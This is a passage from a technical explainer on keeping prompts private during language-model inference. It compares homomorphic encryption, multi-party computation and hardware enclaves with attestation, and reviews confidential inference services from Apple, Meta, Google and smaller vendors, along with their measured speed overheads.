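The table lists the main results. The teams used different hardware and settings, so comparisons between rows are only rough. For this reason, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) re-tested a selection of earlier systems under standard conditions in *SoK: Private Transformer-Based Model Inference*.

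| Work | Model | Encrypted tokens | Hardware | First token | Each later token | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayashankar and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 128 | 8 B200s | 43 s (run) | not reported | multiple-choice check only |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 128 | 8 RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 s (run) | not reported | 0.035% error in final numbers |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 128 | 1 H100 | 366 s (run) | not reported | perplexity 12.67 to 12.79 (unencrypted test) |
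| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 64 | 1 A100 | averaged into later tokens | 97 s (estimate) | no change in perplexity (unencrypted test) |
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | last 128 of 4,096 | 8 RTX 4090s | 85 s (estimate) | 33 s (estimate) | no change in perplexity (simulation) |

### Memory and model size

Encrypted inference also needs a great deal of memory. The weights of Llama-3-8B normally take about 16 gigabytes. To multiply them with ciphertexts, the server has to store them as polynomials with very large coefficients, which would take 112 terabytes. Jayashankar and colleagues found repeated patterns in this format and compressed the weights without loss to 982 gigabytes. This is still far more than one graphics processor can hold, so Cerium keeps loading weights from the server's main memory as it computes.

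Jayashankar and colleagues estimate that the user's device has to send 10 to 50 gigabytes of extra key material for AI workloads. At 100 megabits a second, the upload would take between 13 minutes and more than an hour, but it is needed only once for each key. Encryption also enlarges the store of numbers from earlier tokens, which reaches about 17 gigabytes for 1,024 tokens in Yu and colleagues' system.

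Every model here is small by current standards. The leading American companies don't publish the sizes of their frontier models, but Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, 125 times as many as Llama-3-8B. Kimi K2 reduces computation by using only a small share of its parameters for each token, selected according to the text. A server that can't read the text can't select them in the usual way.

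The prompts are also short. The lawyer's letter would probably not fit in 128 tokens, and computation grows faster than prompt length because attention compares every token with every earlier one. Doubling the number of encrypted tokens roughly quadruples the attention work.

### Encrypting less, or computing faster

One way to reduce the overhead is to encrypt only the private part of the prompt. In Park and colleagues' system, the server first processes 3,968 unencrypted tokens at ordinary speed and stores the results, then processes the last 128 tokens under encryption. In an example from their slides, a user discusses tea houses in Taipei without encryption and encrypts only the final message, which says where the user will be that afternoon. They chose this approach because, according to the slides, encrypting the whole process "is impractical".

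The savings stop once the encrypted part begins. Any number that depends on an encrypted token is itself encrypted, including the whole answer, so each token of the reply is still generated at the slower encrypted speed. The server can read the rest of the prompt. If the lawyer put the standard terms first and the client's name and lowest acceptable amount last, the provider would still learn that a dispute exists and how the two sides propose to settle it. The user also has to judge correctly which details are sensitive.

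Several teams have designed special processors for homomorphic encryption, which would keep the whole prompt encrypted, but the reported speeds come from simulations. Jayashankar and colleagues found that Cerium, running on eight B200s, about matched the projected speed of one design, CraterLake. The fastest design, an eight-chip version of Cinnamon by Jayashankar, Chen and colleagues (2025), would be 4.4 times as fast as Cerium. That is a modest gain for chips that are expensive to make, given that encrypted inference is thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. The designs also fix their schedule of operations in advance, and Jayashankar and colleagues say this prevents them from running models as large as Llama-3-8B, which overflow the chips' memory.

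A third option runs the hardest steps in an enclave. Ordinary processors multiply the encrypted numbers by the weights, and the enclave decrypts the results, computes softmax exactly and encrypts them again. This removes the need for polynomial approximations and can replace bootstrapping. *Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference in Practice* (Andreoletti, Rudi and colleagues, 2026) places designs that add cryptography to trusted hardware between pure enclaves and pure encryption, in both the computation they need and how much they rely on the hardware. The user loses the main advantage of homomorphic encryption because the enclave holds the key. Anyone who breaks into the enclave can read the text, so the user must trust the chip maker.

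### Splitting the prompt between servers

Multi-party computation doesn't require trusting the chip maker, and it avoids most of the heavy encrypted arithmetic. It usually relies on secret sharing, which splits each number into random-looking pieces. To hide the number 7, with all arithmetic again modulo 1000, the laptop picks 412 at random and sends it to one server, then sends 595 to another. The two add up to 1,007, which is 7 modulo 1000. Neither piece alone gives any information about the 7.

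To hide 5 as well, the laptop might send 830 to the first server and 175 to the second. Each server adds its two pieces and keeps the last three digits, which gives 242 on the first and 770 on the second. The laptop adds these to get 1,012 and again keeps the last three digits, which gives 12. The servers have added 7 and 5 using only ordinary addition, without exchanging any data.

Multiplying two hidden numbers is harder than adding them. The product includes terms that combine the first server's piece of one number with the second server's piece of the other, so the servers have to exchange disguised messages. Comparisons and softmax need many exchanges. If a pass through the model needs a thousand exchanges in a row and each takes 4 milliseconds to cross the network, the servers spend 4 seconds waiting, however fast their processors are.

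Privacy depends on the two servers not colluding, because anyone who obtains both pieces of a number can add them to recover it. The servers should therefore belong to organisations that would not cooperate against the user, and should not rent machines from the same cloud company. The user can't verify that the servers are keeping their pieces apart. Most systems also assume that every party follows the protocol. The lawyer's laptop could instead be one of the two parties, with the provider as the other. That removes the worry about collusion, but the laptop must compute and exchange data for every token.

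Measurements show how much this communication slows inference. PUMA, which splits the work among three servers, took about five minutes to produce one token with LLaMA-7B. BOLT, which combines multi-party computation with homomorphic encryption, took 91 seconds to run BERT-Base on 128 tokens over a fast local network. Jayashankar and colleagues, who quote the BOLT figure, ran the same task in 8.8 seconds with homomorphic encryption alone, but they needed eight top-end processors.

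Computation adds time as well as communication. *Federated Inference* (2026) describes tests on two very small neural networks with no network delay. Going from two parties to five raised the time from under a second to several seconds through the extra computation alone.

Newer designs do more of the work in advance. *FuseFSS* (2026) uses function secret sharing between two servers, each with one graphics processor. Before each inference, some party generates one-time keys for the difficult steps, so the servers need fewer exchanges during the inference itself. Every inference needs new keys, which take time to generate and space to store. The paper's times for servers in different places are projected from assumed network speeds.

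### Vendors' claims and the reviews of 2026

In September 2025, the chip company Cornami and the startup DESILO announced a "deployable" language model under homomorphic encryption that runs at "near plaintext speeds" (Cornami, 2025). The announcement does not specify the model, prompt length, hardware or running time. In it, Craig Gentry, Cornami's chief scientist for algorithms, attributes the speed to a fast method for multiplying encrypted data by the model's weights, a step that Cornami says affects more than 90% of a language model's computation.

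That share may be right for ordinary inference, but encryption changes how the time is divided. In Yu and colleagues' breakdown of one Llama-3-8B layer, multiplying by the weights took about 0.7 of the 3.02 seconds, so removing that step would make the layer about 30% faster. In Fan and colleagues' system, the stage that includes these multiplications took 5.65 of 11.12 seconds, so removing it would make a layer about twice as fast. Cornami's system may divide its time differently, but outsiders can't tell without published figures.

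Reviews from 2026 are more cautious. Al Badawi and colleagues conclude that homomorphic inference is "algorithmically feasible" for large models but "operationally impractical for many human-facing applications" until the speed gap narrows. Andreoletti and colleagues, two of whom work for Prem AI, recommend enclaves for large-scale use today and treat homomorphic encryption as a long-term goal.

*SoK: Confidential Transformer Inference and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yaluhin, 2026) compared five families of techniques on performance, usefulness and protection against the people a user is worried about. None did well on more than two of the three. Yaluhin also found no design that keeps a prompt private throughout when the model must search a collection of documents before answering, as many office assistants do.

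Some work can tolerate the delay. Jayashankar and colleagues suggest that a law firm could search a client's documents for relevant passages during a lawsuit without seeing the rest. At their system's speed, searching about a million words, split into 10,000 passages of 128 tokens, would take eight B200s five days. That is acceptable in a process that lasts weeks, if an eight-billion-parameter model that processes a hundred words at a time is good enough for the firm.

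## How enclaves and attestation keep a prompt from the operator

With an enclave, the server decrypts the lawyer's letter and runs the model on plaintext, as an ordinary chatbot service does, but inside hardware whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. Because the model doesn't compute on encrypted data, it needs no polynomial approximations or retraining, and its size is much less of an obstacle. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes tests on a model with 397 billion parameters, about fifty times as many as Llama-3-8B.

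The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes two main properties of enclaves. Isolation keeps out other software on the machine, and remote attestation lets someone far away check what is running inside. The lawyer needs both, because without attestation the lawyer would have only the provider's word that the isolation was switched on.

### Processes, virtual machines and graphics processors

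On an ordinary server, the operating system can read any program's memory. In a data centre, the hypervisor, which divides one physical computer into several virtual ones, can read the memory of all of them. The processor blocks this access to an enclave's memory, even for an administrator with full control of the hypervisor.

Early enclaves such as Intel's SGX protected a single process (one running program). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains that they had little memory and needed purpose-built software. They suited a small program that guards a password, but not a language model with many gigabytes of weights.

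A confidential virtual machine isolates a whole virtual computer, including its operating system, so ordinary software runs inside it unchanged. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. *OTRO* (2026) reports that these machines can use several terabytes of memory. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), the processor gives each confidential virtual machine its own temporary key, and a circuit on the chip encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on its way back. A hypervisor that copies the memory therefore gets ciphertext.

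The larger boundary now includes the operating system, where a flaw could expose the letter. For this reason, *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, recommends keeping as little as possible inside the boundary.

The graphics processor that runs the model is a separate device, and the operator could tap the link between it and the main processor. Nvidia therefore added a confidential mode to its Hopper chips, such as the H100, and kept it in the next generation, Blackwell, which includes the B200. The mode works only with a confidential virtual machine. The virtual machine and the graphics processor agree on keys at startup, and the prompt then crosses the link encrypted, through shared memory that the operator can see.

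The letter has to be plaintext again inside the graphics processor. A hardware firewall closes off a protected region of graphics memory, which an administrator could otherwise read directly. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by trying to read all 4.2 million positions in an H100's main block of control registers from outside. In ordinary mode, 7.94% returned a non-zero value, compared with 0.02%, or 1,042 positions, in confidential mode. Nvidia has not published the function of every one of those 1,042 positions, and Gu and colleagues have asked it to explain them.

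Gu and colleagues describe the H100's graphics memory as holding plaintext, protected by the firewall and by the difficulty of opening the sealed package that contains both chip and memory. Nvidia's security model does not cover an attacker who takes the package apart. Some accounts instead describe the memory itself as encrypted.

Large models need several graphics processors, so the links between them need protection too. Nvidia's Blackwell servers encrypt the links among up to eight of them. According to VentureBeat, Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system extends the protection to a whole rack of 72 graphics processors and 36 main processors.

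### One request, from startup to erasure

*OpenPcc* (2026) presents an open-source prototype that serves Llama-3-8B from a TDX virtual machine with one H100. It shows the usual order of events.

Before any prompt arrives, as the virtual machine boots, the machine takes a fingerprint of each piece of software before running it and combines it with a running total called the measurement. In a simplified version, each piece of software has a number, and at each step the machine multiplies the total by 31, adds the next number and keeps the last three digits. If the firmware is 412, the operating system 77 and the model-serving program 903, the total goes from 0 to 412, then 849, then 222. If someone has altered the operating system so that its number is 78, the total goes from 412 to 850 and ends at 253 instead of 222.

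Software that loads later can add to the total but cannot reset it, so a tampered operating system can't hide its own fingerprint. In the toy version, anyone could design a malicious program that also ends at 222. Real machines use cryptographic hash functions such as SHA-384, and nobody knows how to design a malicious program that produces a matching hash.

Next, the main processor signs the measurement with a key that traces back to its manufacturer, and the graphics processor signs a separate report. Nvidia burns a unique secret into each chip at the factory. The chip combines a fused secret with fingerprints of its firmware to create a signing key, and uses that key to sign a report containing 64 measurement records. A chain of five certificates, each used to verify the next, connects the signing key to Nvidia's root certificate.

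Gu and colleagues traced how the checking software handles this evidence. It uses its own stored copy of the root certificate, in case a compromised driver supplies a false one. It checks with Nvidia whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked, and it compares the measurements with the reference values Nvidia publishes for that firmware and driver version.

In the OpenPcc prototype, a service run by Intel checks the evidence from both chips and issues one signed token, valid for five minutes. The server sends this token to the lawyer's laptop, along with a public key that the enclave generated when it started. The matching private key never leaves the enclave.

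The laptop then makes three checks. It verifies Intel's signature on the token. It compares the token's contents with a list of requirements, including an approved measurement and disabled debugging features, since an operator could use a debugger to watch the program run. Finally, it checks that the public key belongs to the machine that Intel examined. Without this check, someone between the laptop and the server could pass along a genuine token with a different key and read whatever the laptop encrypted. The enclave includes its public key in the evidence, and Intel's signed token contains a fingerprint of that key. The laptop computes the fingerprint of the key it received, which won't match the one in the token if the key was substituted.

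The checks enforce only the listed requirements. The prototype accepts a machine even when Intel's service marks the machine's security updates as out of date. That is convenient for a research demonstration, but a law firm would probably want a stricter rule.

The laptop encrypts the letter only at this point, after agreeing on a shared secret with the enclave through a method called Diffie–Hellman key exchange. A toy version uses two public numbers, 5 and 23. The enclave picks the secret number 3, divides 5³ = 125 by 23, and publishes the remainder, 10. The laptop picks the secret number 7 and publishes the remainder of 5⁷, which is 17. The laptop then raises 10 to the power 7, the enclave raises 17 to the power 3, and both get a remainder of 14, the shared secret. An operator who sees 10 and 17 would have to work out 3 or 7 to find 14. That is easy with numbers this small but out of reach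 for today's computers at the sizes in real use.

The laptop derives an encryption key from the shared secret, encrypts the letter with it, and sends the result to a gateway, a server that directs traffic. The gateway can read which machine should receive the request but not the letter itself. Inside the enclave, the serving program decrypts the letter, runs the model, and encrypts the answer with the same key.

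Before sending the answer, the enclave erases the letter. It also erases the intermediate numbers that the model computed from the letter, because researchers have shown that they are enough to reconstruct a prompt. As a result, OpenPcc's model has to process the whole conversation again for every follow-up question.

### Who checks the software

The steps above protect the letter from a cloud company that rents out the machine, but not automatically from the provider, which usually wrote the software inside the enclave. A serving program that sent a copy of every letter to the provider's staff would still boot normally, and the hardware would correctly measure and sign it. An attestation proves only which program is running, so somebody has to find out what that program does.

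Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to open the source code to inspection. The model's owner and the cloud company can share it with each other, which protects those two companies from one another, or they can publish it, so that users and their experts can also look for leaks. If users can't inspect the code, they have to trust the model's owner as well as the hardware.

Publishing source code is not enough, because the machine runs a compiled version of it, and whoever compiles it, or an intruder on the computer that does the compiling, could add something extra. The strongest remedy is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the published code gets exactly the same file, and so the same measurement. This takes deliberate work because compilers and packaging tools often record details such as the time or the order of files, and one changed byte produces a completely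 different measurement. Where a reproducible build isn't possible, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using analysis tools to compare the compiled file with the source, or relying on a build that an independent party has vouched for.

*Mind the Trust Gap*, by Biderman, Narayan and Ré, describes a prototype private chat system built at Stanford on an H100 and an AMD confidential virtual machine. The researchers published the measurement users should expect, but they rented the machine from Microsoft's Azure, which supplied closed-source code for the virtual machine. The measurement therefore covered code that outsiders couldn't read, and the researchers acknowledged that their demonstration required trust in Azure.

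Even open, reproducible code leaves a provider one way to cheat. The provider could publish an honest version for everyone else, prepare a special version for one lawyer, and add that version's measurement to the list of approved software sent to the lawyer's laptop. A transparency log prevents the provider from doing this secretly. The log is a public list of approved software to which the provider can add entries but not remove them, and the laptop rejects any measurement that is not on it. To spy on one customer, the provider would have to add the spying version to the log, where any security researcher could find it.

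The laptop can check that an entry is in the log without downloading all of it. In the usual design, the log's operator computes a fingerprint of each entry, then a fingerprint of each pair of fingerprints, and repeats the pairing until a single fingerprint covers the entire list. To confirm that one entry is included, the laptop needs three other fingerprints if the log has eight entries and about twenty if it has a million. Changing or deleting an old entry would change the final fingerprint, and outsiders who had saved the earlier one would notice. The laptop and the outsiders also have to compare final fingerprints, since a dishonest operator might show one list to the lawyer and another to everyone else.

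Publishing software in a log does not guarantee that anyone examines it. *OpenPcc* compared existing designs and found that Apple publishes the software images for Private Cloud Compute, its own enclave service, in a log, but not enough of the source for outsiders to rebuild them. Google published neither code nor compiled files for its equivalent service, nor did Anthropic for its design. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, plans to open-source the full serving software for its encrypted product so that auditors can confirm that the software does not log or leak data, according to Kerner (2026) in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*.

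### Why the provider should not choose the machine

Suppose an attacker has broken into one enclave server out of a thousand, perhaps through physical access, and that server still produces valid attestations. If the provider's gateway can recognise the lawyer and send every request to that server, the attacker needs only that one, and the laptop's checks would all still pass.

If the gateway can't tell whose request it is handling, it can only spread requests across all the machines. If an attacker has compromised one machine out of 1,000, each request a lawyer sends has a one in a thousand chance of reaching it. Over a hundred requests, the chance that at least one does is about 10%. To read half of what the lawyer sends, the attacker would need to break into about 500 machines, which is harder to do and to hide.

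Apple and OpenPCC both send requests through a relay run by a different company, which hides the user's internet address from the provider. This keeps the user anonymous only if the relay and the provider don't cooperate and the request carries nothing else that identifies the sender, such as a normal account login.

### Protecting the weights with the same hardware

Attestation can also keep both the lawyer's letter and the provider's weights secret, because each side sends its secret only to an enclave it has checked. The software company Red Hat calls this mutual attestation in *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) and is developing the idea with Tinfoil, Servan-Schreiber's firm.

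In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design, the provider encrypts the weights, which can then be kept in ordinary cloud storage, and stores the key on a separate key server. When an enclave starts, it sends the key server its attestation and a temporary public key. The key server checks the measurement in the attestation against the provider's approved list and, if it matches, encrypts the weights' key so that only that enclave can open it and decrypt the weights.

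The program in the enclave is a general loader that contains no secrets. It fetches a model, decrypts it and runs it, so the provider can publish the loader's code without revealing anything about the model. This partly addresses Servan-Schreiber's worry that closed companies won't open their serving software, because most of that software can stay private outside the enclave. But the measurement identifies the loader, not the weights it loads, so the lawyer still couldn't tell from it which model wrote the reply unless the loader also reported a fingerprint of the weights.

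The key server becomes the weak point, and the report compares three places to put it. The cloud company's own key service is the easiest option, but the cloud company, or an intruder who took over the provider's cloud account, could change the access rules and decrypt the weights. A server that the provider runs itself removes that risk, but the provider must build a secure key system and connect to it over an outside network. The third option is to put the key server inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves it. The think tank RAND calls for enclave-held keys for models so dangerous that the most capable states might try to steal them.

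If the provider discovers a flaw in an old loader, it has to remove that version from the approved list. Otherwise an attacker could run the old loader and the key server would still release the key.

*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that anyone who wants to steal a model's weights has to break the same protections that guard users' prompts. This gives the provider a reason to keep those protections strong, because a company that would spend little to protect users' prompts may spend a great deal to protect a model that cost it billions to develop.

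Anthropic has not announced a service built on this design. In a companion post, *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, it called its work a sketch and said it was too early to predict what features might follow. The post also describes a version Anthropic was building for its own use. In that version, a small trusted loader runs in a separate virtual machine and accepts only programs that Anthropic's build system has signed, after several engineers have reviewed the code. The rest of the system handles encrypted data.

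That version would protect the lawyer less than the full design. The letter arrives encrypted, but Anthropic's separate API server decrypts and processes it before encrypting it again for the loader. The post does not explain how Anthropic would secure that server. Because not all AI chips support confidential computing, Anthropic also said it would rely on its cloud suppliers to secure the data centres and the hypervisors, so users would still have to trust the operator. The post suggests going further by letting outside organisations validate the loader and run their own key servers, so that Anthropic alone would not decide which software is trustworthy.

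Anthropic has since put other security work first. Its *Previous goals* (2026) lists a feasibility study on using confidential computing throughout model development among seven candidate projects in February 2026. By April the company had chosen two others. One of them produced a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights, and Anthropic now signs all its internal token traffic. This work helps the company detect tampering with its models but does not hide prompts from it.

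Other firms already sell or distribute parts of the design. Cohere's encrypted service runs in confidential virtual machines and, according to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, uses the same Intel attestation service as OpenPcc. Google Cloud offers software that lets an app send encrypted prompts only to a server that has passed attestation. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Nvidia launched Confidential Bare Metal, which lets frontier developers run their models on other companies' dedicated servers while protecting the models and data.

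### Trusting a manufacturer or a mathematical assumption

Homomorphic encryption and enclaves both hide the prompt from the operator during computation, but they depend on different assumptions. With homomorphic encryption, the server never has the key, so the operator couldn't read the prompt even by taking the machine apart, provided that the underlying lattice problem is as hard as cryptographers believe. With an enclave, the key and the plaintext are both in the server. The operator can't reach them as long as the chips work as designed, the manufacturer's signing keys stay secret and the software inside the enclave has no serious flaw.

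Biderman and colleagues acknowledge that they depend on the manufacturers. "In Jensen and Lisa We Trust," they write, referring to Jensen Huang and Lisa Su, who run Nvidia and AMD. The lawyer would be trusting companies that have no obvious use for the letter instead of the company that holds it. This is an improvement, but a smaller one when the manufacturer also runs the service. *OpenPcc* makes this criticism of Apple, which designs the chips, operates the servers and vouches for both.

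Enclaves and homomorphic encryption also fail differently. A flaw in one generation of chips may have a fix, and laptops can then refuse to connect to servers that haven't installed it. If the lattice problem behind homomorphic encryption turned out to be easy, no patch could protect ciphertexts the provider had already stored. Enclaves have a similar weakness because they rely on ordinary cryptography to protect the prompt on its way to the server. A large quantum computer would break the elliptic-curve key exchange in OpenPcc, so an operator who records the encrypted traffic today might be able to read it later.

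Enclaves offer two things that the encrypted systems described earlier do not. Attestation gives the lawyer evidence about which software handled the letter, whereas a homomorphic server can return the result of a different computation without the laptop detecting it. Enclaves can also hide the model's weights from a cloud company. In the homomorphic systems the server holds the weights in plaintext, so a provider that rents its machines would expose the weights to the company that owns them.

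## Confidential inference services and their overhead

Apple, Meta and Google run AI features in enclaves, and smaller companies sell access to open-weight models inside them. The services differ in which model they run, whose hardware they use and how much outsiders can check. An enclave usually slows a large model by only a few percent, much less than homomorphic encryption does.

### Apple's five requirements

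Apple announced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for the models on its phones and laptops. PCC runs Apple's models on servers built around Apple's chips. *Private Cloud Compute*, the post that introduced the system, set five requirements, each of which rules out something that ordinary cloud services do.

Stateless computation means that a server may use the lawyer's letter only to answer the request and must keep nothing afterwards. The program that runs the model deletes the letter once it has replied. The server also generates a new random key for its disk at every restart, so any data a bug left there becomes unreadable.

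Apple requires the privacy guarantees of Private Cloud Compute (PCC) to be enforced by technical limits that outsiders can analyse, without relying on equipment elsewhere in the data centre. Many services decrypt traffic at a load balancer, a machine that spreads requests across servers, where an engineer fixing a fault could accidentally log thousands of prompts. PCC avoids this risk by not giving its load balancers the decryption keys.

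Apple also allows no privileged runtime access. It left out debugging tools, as well as remote shells, which let an engineer log in to a running machine from elsewhere. Staff can't add them during an outage because a server runs only code that Apple signed in advance.

Non-targetability defends against an attacker who controls one server and wants a particular person's requests. PCC uses the outside relay described earlier and replaces the user's login with a single-use credential. Apple signs the credential without seeing its contents, so the signature shows that the request is genuine without identifying the sender. The phone then encrypts the letter for a small group of servers, so any one compromised server can decrypt only a small share of all requests. Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing it, and an outside observer watches the checks when the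 server reaches the data centre.

The last requirement, verifiable transparency, is that researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the servers run it. Phones send prompts only to servers whose software is listed in Apple's public log. But Apple has up to 90 days after logging a build to publish the software, so a build could handle prompts for that long before anyone outside Apple could examine it. Researchers can run a simulated PCC server on a Mac, and Apple pays for the flaws they report. One finder received $150,000, according to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026). Apple has also commissioned an independent audit of the system it uses to prepare the servers.

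### Apple's models on Google's machines

In June 2026, Apple extended PCC to computers it does not own. Apple had worked with Google to build its newest models from the technology behind Gemini. The largest workloads go to a model called AFM Cloud Pro, which runs on Nvidia processors in Google's data centres (凤凰网, *苹果iOS 27新增提示：AI生图等任务会发送数据给谷歌云*, 2026). The servers combine Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Intel's TDX with Titan, a Google chip that checks the machine's firmware at startup, according to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (2026), by Patil and Lagar-Cavilla of Google.

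This partly answers the criticism that Apple makes the chips, runs the servers and vouches for both. Google runs the machines in its cloud, Intel and Nvidia supply security hardware alongside Google's Titan chip, and Apple controls the software. But the lawyer's letter is now in a building owned by Google, which has no direct relationship with the lawyer.

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two safeguards against tampered or fake hardware. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the PCC fleet, so a doctored machine added to the fleet would not match the record. For any component that could leak user data, the attestation must also rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. Someone who stole one vendor's signing key would still have to defeat the other vendor's protection to pass off a fake component. Apple has not named the vendors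 in each pair, which would be useful to know because Google both runs the machines and makes one of the security chips. InfoQ (2026) interpreted the safeguards as a sign that Apple has little trust in the infrastructure it rents.

Apple doesn't rely on the enclave alone either. The software that hosts the virtual machines normally sits outside the protected boundary, but Apple also requires it to be locked down and open to inspection, partly because someone who controls the host can sometimes learn about an enclave without reading its memory. Apple and Google therefore built an open-source version of the host software.

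Apple wrote in June that the Google version would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" over the summer preview. The preview ended when iOS 27 came out in September, but Apple does not seem to have announced that the set is complete. It promised an updated security guide for later in the year.

In July, Apple began warning users when certain features, such as generating graphics in Pages and Keynote, send data to Google Cloud (Christoffel, 2026, *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google*). Other companies' apps can also use Apple's Private Cloud Compute. Hedy AI, a meeting assistant, has offered it as an option since iOS 27 launched (Scott, 2026, *Hedy AI Brings Apple (NASDAQ: AAPL) Private Cloud Compute To Its Meeting Assistant*).

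### Meta and Google

WhatsApp's end-to-end encryption keeps messages from Meta, so Meta could not summarise them on an ordinary server without giving up that protection. *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes Meta's solution, Private Processing. The model runs in confidential virtual machines with graphics processors in confidential mode. Requests pass through an outside relay, and the phone checks each machine's measurement against a log that another company hosts. Meta promised to publish the compiled software and the source code for some components, including the part that checks attestations.

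The first uses were summaries and writing suggestions. On 13 May 2026, Meta launched Incognito Chat, a general chatbot on the same system, and described it in *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI*. The chatbot runs Muse Spark, a larger model than the earlier features use, according to Tokenfeed's *Meta gives you a private room to tell an AI your secrets*. Meta keeps no history, and the model loses the conversation when the user closes the app or locks the phone.

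The feature was still rolling out when TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) reviewed it in August. TechRepublic also reported a security firm's finding from May that much of the public log did not appear to be in active use. The finding raised doubts about outside checking but did not show that Meta could read chats.

Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September, asks for access to email, calendars and health data. Each user gets a virtual machine, but an ordinary virtual machine does not hide that data from the company that runs the hardware. *Meta's new motto* (Fried, 2026) described a confidential option that would shut Meta out as "soon-to-be-available", and by default Meta can train its models on what people do with Muse. *Meta Muse AI Agent Raises Privacy Concerns at Launch* (Chen, 2026) reported that Meta planned the confidential version for later in 2026, but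 it does not appear to have arrived by early December. Meta is also bringing Private Processing to its AI glasses, according to *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses* (Pogorelec, 2026).

Google's equivalent, Private AI Compute, runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips alongside AMD's confidential virtual machines. *OpenPcc* criticized it for publishing nothing that outsiders could inspect. In September, *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Google had since released an updated technical brief, a tamper-proof public record of its server software and the results of an independent audit. The record should let devices reject altered software before they send anything, but it discloses less than the full source code would.

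### Open-weight models for sale

A law firm that wants to build a private model into its own software needs a different service. Phala, one of the smaller companies in this market, offers open-weight models that run in enclaves. In November 2026, Phala's *Confidential AI Models* listed Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those prices, sending the lawyer's letter as 1,000 tokens and getting 1,000 back would cost 1.2 cents.

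Phala's customers can keep their existing code and change only the address it calls. Phala supplies an attestation report and a signed receipt with a fingerprint of the response, so customers can later check which machine and model route handled a request. It forwards some requests to other companies that run enclaves, and its gateway records the check on them. Tinfoil, Servan-Schreiber's company, sells a similar private chat service.

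### Frontier models with the provider shut out

As of early December 2026, no provider seems to sell hosted access to its flagship frontier model with attested inference that keeps the provider from reading prompts. The evidence is a lack of announcements, which could miss a recent launch or a private contract. The nearest known steps at OpenAI and Anthropic are the client-side encryption on Stuckey's roadmap and the enclave design that Anthropic called a sketch, neither of which is a product.

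Meta comes closest, because Incognito Chat puts a strong proprietary model behind attestation. That model, Muse Spark, ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from many tests, according to *Life After Llama* (2026). But Incognito Chat is a consumer feature. When Muse Spark came out in April, Meta offered it to other companies only as a "private preview" for selected partners, Fortune (2026) reported, so a law firm could not just buy access and connect the model to its document system.

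Google runs Gemini models in enclaves for features in its own products. In 2025 it announced that businesses could run Gemini on Nvidia processors in confidential mode, but in their own data centres. Cohere sells encrypted access to its own models, which are not among the most capable available. A customer can therefore have attestation or one of the leading closed models, but apparently not both from the same hosted service.

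### How much speed an enclave costs

The measured slowdown is small, so technical difficulty does not obviously explain the gap. The graphics processor computes on plaintext at its usual speed. The extra work comes from encryption, as the main processor encrypts each batch of instructions it sends to the graphics processor, and the graphics processor encrypts the results it sends back. If this adds 0.2 milliseconds to every step, a small model that takes 2 milliseconds per step becomes 10% slower, while a large one that takes 20 milliseconds becomes 1% slower.

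Nvidia advertises that its Blackwell chips run at up to 98% of normal speed in confidential mode. It tested Qwen3.5, the 397-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier, with confidential mode on and off and everything else unchanged. Only two of the 14 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests reached 98%. The median was about 96.5%, and the worst was 92.5%. These are good results, but Nvidia sells the hardware. It also recorded the time to the first token but left those figures out of the published table.

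Two other teams tested the older H100. Biderman and colleagues ran models of three sizes on a rented Azure machine in 2025. *OpenPcc* describes tests of Llama-3-8B with four prompt lengths, from 32 to 1,024 tokens, and four batch sizes. The table shows the overhead each team measured with protection turned on.

| Test | Model size (parameters) | Hardware | Conditions | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
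| Nvidia | 397 billion | Blackwell Ultra, Intel TDX | 1,024-token prompts, 4 to 256 requests at once | 2.0% to 7.5% less output |
| Nvidia | 397 billion | Blackwell Ultra, Intel TDX | 8,192-token prompts, 4 to 256 requests at once | 1.0% to 3.6% less output |
| Biderman and colleagues | 3 billion | H100, AMD SEV-SNP | batches of 4 to 16 | about 28.5% slower |
| Biderman and colleagues | 8 billion | H100, AMD SEV-SNP | batches of 4 to 16 | about 4.6% slower |
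| Biderman and colleagues | 32 billion | H100, AMD SEV-SNP | average over batches of 1 to 128 | 0.3% fewer queries a second |
| *OpenPcc* | 8 billion | H100, Intel TDX | median of 16 settings | 6.73% longer to first token, 3.78% slower writing |

Overhead is proportionally highest for short requests to small models. In OpenPcc's worst case, a single 32-token prompt, the first token took 28.9% longer to arrive. With four such prompts at once, the wait rose from 31.1 to 35.6 milliseconds, a difference nobody would notice. With 64 prompts of 1,024 tokens, protection added less than 1% to a wait of 2.7 seconds.

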